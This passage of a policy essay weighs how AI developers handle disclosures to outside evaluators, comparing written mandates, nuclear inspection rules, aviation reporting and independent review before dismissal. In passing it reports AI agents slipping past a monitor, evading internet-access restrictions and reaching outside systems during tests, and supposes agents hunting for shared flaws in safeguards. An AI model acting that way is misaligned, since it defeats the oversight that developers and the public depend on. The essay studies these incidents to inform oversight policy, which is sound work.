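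But staff need to trust their employer as well as their colleagues. Korbak and colleagues write that safety depends on people working in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways with each other and with third parties". A company damages that trust too when it asks to see people's private messages and then dismisses them on a general accusation. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because a government regulator inspects the same plants, while frontier developers have no such inspector. Frankness between colleagues also achieves little when executives don't act on it.

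The last premise is that outside evaluators have access to AI companies mostly because the companies allow it. A developer that loses secrets through one evaluator will probably admit fewer evaluators afterward, and the public will then learn less than it would have under stricter confidentiality rules.

This argument is convincing as long as access is voluntary. A nuclear plant can't turn an inspector away because it disliked the last report, and a developer subject to Illinois's audit requirement won't be able to avoid an audit altogether. Developers also gain from evaluators' work, as OpenAI did when it referred members of Congress to METR's work. OpenAI named METR to its new programme only weeks after dismissing Korbak, so one disputed contact evidently doesn't have to end a relationship. But it gave evaluators narrower access than Altman had promised, which is roughly what we would expect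 if the premise is true.

Companies therefore have good reasons to limit what information leaves the company and who receives it. These reasons don't show that a company alone should decide who can receive information about its own failures.

### Written mandates and classes of data

The easiest reform is for a company to write down what staff who deal with evaluators may tell them. A useful written mandate would name the employee, the project and the people at the evaluator, sort information into classes, and specify who can approve an exception and how quickly. An invented mandate for Dana might look like this:

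| Material | What Dana may do |
|---|---|
| How many delegated tasks the monitor missed | Tell anyone on the evaluator's named team |
| Transcripts of the second agent's work | Send them once a colleague has removed details of unreleased models, within one working day |
| A working method for getting an agent past the monitor | Show it on site to two named people, with the security team's approval |
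| Design of the company's next model | Share nothing without an executive's written permission |

The mandate should also cover conversation, because evaluators learn a lot from follow-up questions. It could let Dana explain anything in a document the evaluator is already allowed to read. If nobody answers her request for an exception in time, she could be free to tell the evaluator that she has asked, without revealing the material.

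Korbak would have gained the most from a written mandate, if his account is right. If he had broken its terms, OpenAI would have gained instead, because it could have pointed to the line he broke. Balesni was negotiating with several companies, so he would have needed a different mandate and probably an executive's approval of each document. A mandate would not have helped Wang, but Aschenbrenner could have used one to check whether a sentence about AGI timelines needed permission before he sent it to three outsiders.

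A company could abuse the system by putting almost everything in the most restricted class. Evaluators could resist this if they saw the list of classes before signing their own contract. The classes will also go out of date, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. No list written in June 2026 would have anticipated everything METR asked about in August, so a mandate should require that someone who makes an honest first mistake be corrected. A company could reasonably make exceptions for a few things, such as model weights.

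### David Robinson's nuclear comparison

Mandates leave the company in charge. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thinks frontier developers need to learn from industries under much tighter control. He announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, two days after news of the three dismissals broke. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). These reports were one of the main ways the public learned about the risks of OpenAI's models.

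Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that this approach inevitably produces failures, and that their stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable. His main example was the Hugging Face break-in. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes him calling such mistakes typical, given "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

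Robinson proposes running AI companies more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*), so that one person's error could not lead to disaster. He also wants a new science of controlling autonomous agents. He considers regulation necessary but doesn't expect new laws to be enough.

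OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that OpenAI had that week shelved the launch of a model that failed its own safety tests. This counts somewhat against Robinson's description of a company rushing from launch to launch. But a test just before launch is only one safeguard, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

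Robinson is a better witness on how OpenAI works than on how likely a catastrophe is. Josh Marshall notes in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Marshall finds him more credible than most insiders because he joined OpenAI sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers. But he also suspects that Robinson absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there.

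### What nuclear workers may tell inspectors

News reports describe Robinson's essay as an argument about engineering and management, but the nuclear industry also has detailed rules about who may speak to whom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American plants. It tells workers that its inspectors can observe only a sample of daily activities, which is one reason it wants workers to come forward.

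The federal regulation *Consultation with workers during inspections* (eCFR) lets inspectors talk privately with workers as much as the inspectors think an effective inspection requires. It also lets any worker privately tell an inspector, orally or in writing, about a past or present condition that the worker has reason to believe caused or contributed to a violation or to unnecessary radiation exposure. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the employer's representatives may accompany inspectors during the other phases of a visit.

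This is almost the opposite of Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI. A nuclear worker can speak without being on an approved list and without her employer knowing.

Workers may choose a representative to accompany the inspectors. To protect commercial secrets, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires this representative to be someone the company has already authorised to enter if the area contains proprietary information. The restriction doesn't stop other workers from speaking to the inspectors.

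A separate regulation, *Employee protection*, forbids licensees and their contractors from punishing workers for reporting possible violations to the NRC or to their employer. It also protects workers who testify before Congress or refuse to do something unlawful after pointing out that it is illegal. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate and compensate the worker. Employment agreements and settlements may not discourage workers from reporting. A matching rule, eCFR's *Employee protection*, also covers companies that hold or seek approval for a standard reactor design. Their position is closer to an AI developer's than a plant operator's is.

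The NRC can fine an employer that retaliates or revoke its licence. SB 53 provides for neither penalty when a developer retaliates, so the nuclear rule is a much stronger deterrent, at least on paper. But an employer can still dismiss a worker who has made a protected report if it has a legitimate reason, and the nuclear rule doesn't name private evaluators or journalists as recipients. If it were copied literally, talking to METR would have been as unprotected as it was in San Francisco, though Korbak would have had a better claim if METR were a government inspectorate.

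Enforcement has also proved difficult. The NRC withdrew its enforcement action against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*, from Pillsbury, a law firm that plainly approves of the outcome, reports a ruling that investigating a complaint is not retaliation if the investigation has no tangible effect on anyone's pay or working conditions. By that reasoning, OpenAI's request to see three researchers' phones might not have counted as retaliation even if the company had made it for a bad reason, though their dismissals certainly could have.

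### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

Nuclear workers who report a safety problem can usually cite a written requirement that has been broken. Regulators have spent decades studying how reactors fail and using what they learned to write rules about valves, pumps and radiation doses. Nobody has comparable rules for AI agents, which is presumably why Robinson wants a new science. Dana's inspector might understand her concern and still have no rule to enforce except the company's own promise.

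Backup systems may also work less well for AI. Suppose a nuclear reactor has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. If one hidden flaw disables them all, they fail together once in 100. Engineers try to avoid such flaws in reactors, but an AI agent might actively search for them. OpenAI's agents found a way round the restrictions on their internet access, and an agent capable of that might defeat several safeguards with the same method.

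The nuclear and AI industries also differ in how fast their technology changes and in what they need to keep secret. An inspector can use knowledge of how a reactor works for years, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months. A rival utility would learn almost nothing useful from a report about a leaking pump, but a report about a model's hidden reasoning may describe the design that gives its developer an advantage. The comparison therefore supports giving inspectors private access more than it supports publishing their findings.

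### A cleared government office

The AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors would be government staff who have security clearances, understand AI and can visit developers without an invitation. Any employee could speak to them privately. Their office could then demand the relevant records, so the employee would not need to copy transcripts or remove files. The office would have to answer the employee within a fixed time, and act faster before a launch.

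California already protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, and the pending federal bill would protect many more people. But a legal right to report won't help Dana much if the official who receives her memo doesn't understand it or can't demand the records.

The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring could have taken the same warning to such an office before the Hugging Face break-in. Aschenbrenner could have reported the danger of foreign spies to it. The office would have helped Korbak and Balesni less, because their work required them to talk to private organisations and other companies.

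A government office has its own interests. Officials buy AI systems and worry about falling behind other countries, so they might fail to act on a report that threatened a project they wanted. An administration that disliked a company could use employees' reports as an excuse to harass it. The office would also hold a record of every developer's weaknesses, which foreign spies would badly want. Congress could require the office to provide regular figures on how many reports it received and how it resolved them, and could let an independent inspector read the files. This would make inaction easier to detect but would do little to prevent theft of the files.

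### Evaluators as protected recipients

Legislators could instead add evaluators to the list of people to whom an employee may safely report. A public body would accredit evaluators that met standards for expertise, security and independence. The law would protect an employee who reasonably believed that her information showed a serious danger or a violation, and who shared no more than the evaluator needed to understand it. The evaluator would have to keep real secrets confidential but could pass the warning to the government, even if its contract with the developer prohibited this.

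This reform is the most relevant to Korbak. He would have had a strong claim if he explained how the agents got past a safeguard, but none if he mentioned an unrelated feature of the next model. Balesni could have used it only if he shared his materials with an accredited evaluator to warn of a danger, and a proposal sent to a rival company would not qualify.

If this law protected reports only to evaluators already working with the developer, it could reduce disclosure, because a company could leave its employees with no protected recipient by not working with any evaluators. Protecting reports to accredited evaluators instead would avoid that problem but create others. An evaluator's staff may have friends at rival companies or later work there, and a small nonprofit may be easier to hack than the developer. Developers might also tell evaluators less in official meetings if they expected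 employees to fill in the gaps. I expect these risks to be tolerable with a few well-secured organisations but much less so with dozens.

### Reports without names

American aviation has a system for people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

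The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove other identifying details before they share the lesson.

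The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone unless they concern an accident or a crime, in which case NASA passes them on with names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and doesn't call the person's competence into question. The FAA also must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must show that she sent NASA a report within ten days.

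A reporting system for AI could collect near misses from every frontier developer and publish the lessons without naming the company. Internal models at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests, and a shared report of the first incident might have warned the other company. Its leniency for honest mistakes best fits Wang's account of the executive's email.

But the FAA's leniency doesn't bind an airline, which can still discipline its pilot. Many airlines have a separate programme for this, in which representatives of the company, the FAA and usually the union review reports together and favour correction over punishment. An AI scheme would need a similar promise from employers. Removing names would also protect fewer people at AI companies, because thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, while perhaps five people maintain Dana's monitor. And most AI whistleblowers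 want to report their company's conduct, but a system designed for people to report their own errors handles that badly.

An employee who isn't sure she has anything to report may need advice first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service called Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to independent experts without asking for confidential information. She could ask, for example, how serious it would be if a monitor never saw tasks that one agent passed to another. An expert could answer without knowing her name, her employer or the model.

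Such advice might have helped Lemoine before he published his conversations with LaMDA, though Google had already told him he was wrong and he might not have believed a stranger either. It would not have helped Mitchell or Wang, whose disputes did not depend on a technical judgment. The main weakness is that a question vague enough to protect secrets may not get a useful answer. A reassuring answer could also persuade Dana to drop a warning that the full transcripts would have justified. The service has to guard against experts who work for a rival and outsiders who pose as insiders. Even a carefully worded question can reveal that some company has the problem.

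### Review before dismissal

None of these channels stops a company from dismissing someone without first explaining why. A developer could agree to have an independent reviewer examine the case before it dismisses a safety researcher over a disclosure. The reviewer might be a retired judge with a technical adviser, both bound to secrecy. The company could cut off the researcher's access at once but would keep paying her during the review, which would take two or three weeks.

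The reviewer would read the messages, hear the employee's reply and decide whether a rule existed, whether she broke it and whether the company had punished others for the same conduct. The reviewer could then publish a short finding on these points without revealing the secret, for example that an employee sent restricted design details to someone she knew had no permission to see them.

This design would have helped more people in the known cases than any other. Korbak could have learned which communication OpenAI objected to, a reviewer could have checked Wang's account against the email logs, and Google would have had to say whose accounts received Mitchell's files. Izmailov might at least have faced a precise accusation instead of a vague one, though Lemoine would probably still have lost. The design might also have helped OpenAI, because its denials would be much more persuasive if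 someone independent had read the evidence.

A company could defeat the review by choosing a friendly reviewer, withholding messages or calling the dismissal a reorganisation. It could also stop giving people the title of safety researcher, so the agreement would have to cover anyone accused of an improper disclosure about safety. An employee who really had sold secrets would get a few more weeks' pay and time to prepare her defence, but this would do little harm if the company had cut off her access.

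The harder choice is whether the reviewer's decision should bind the company. Executives can't easily work with someone they no longer trust, even if she broke no rule. A reviewer could let them end her employment on condition that they compensate her fairly, let her keep her equity and withdraw the accusation. She would still lose her job, but her former colleagues would know she hadn't lost it for talking to an evaluator.
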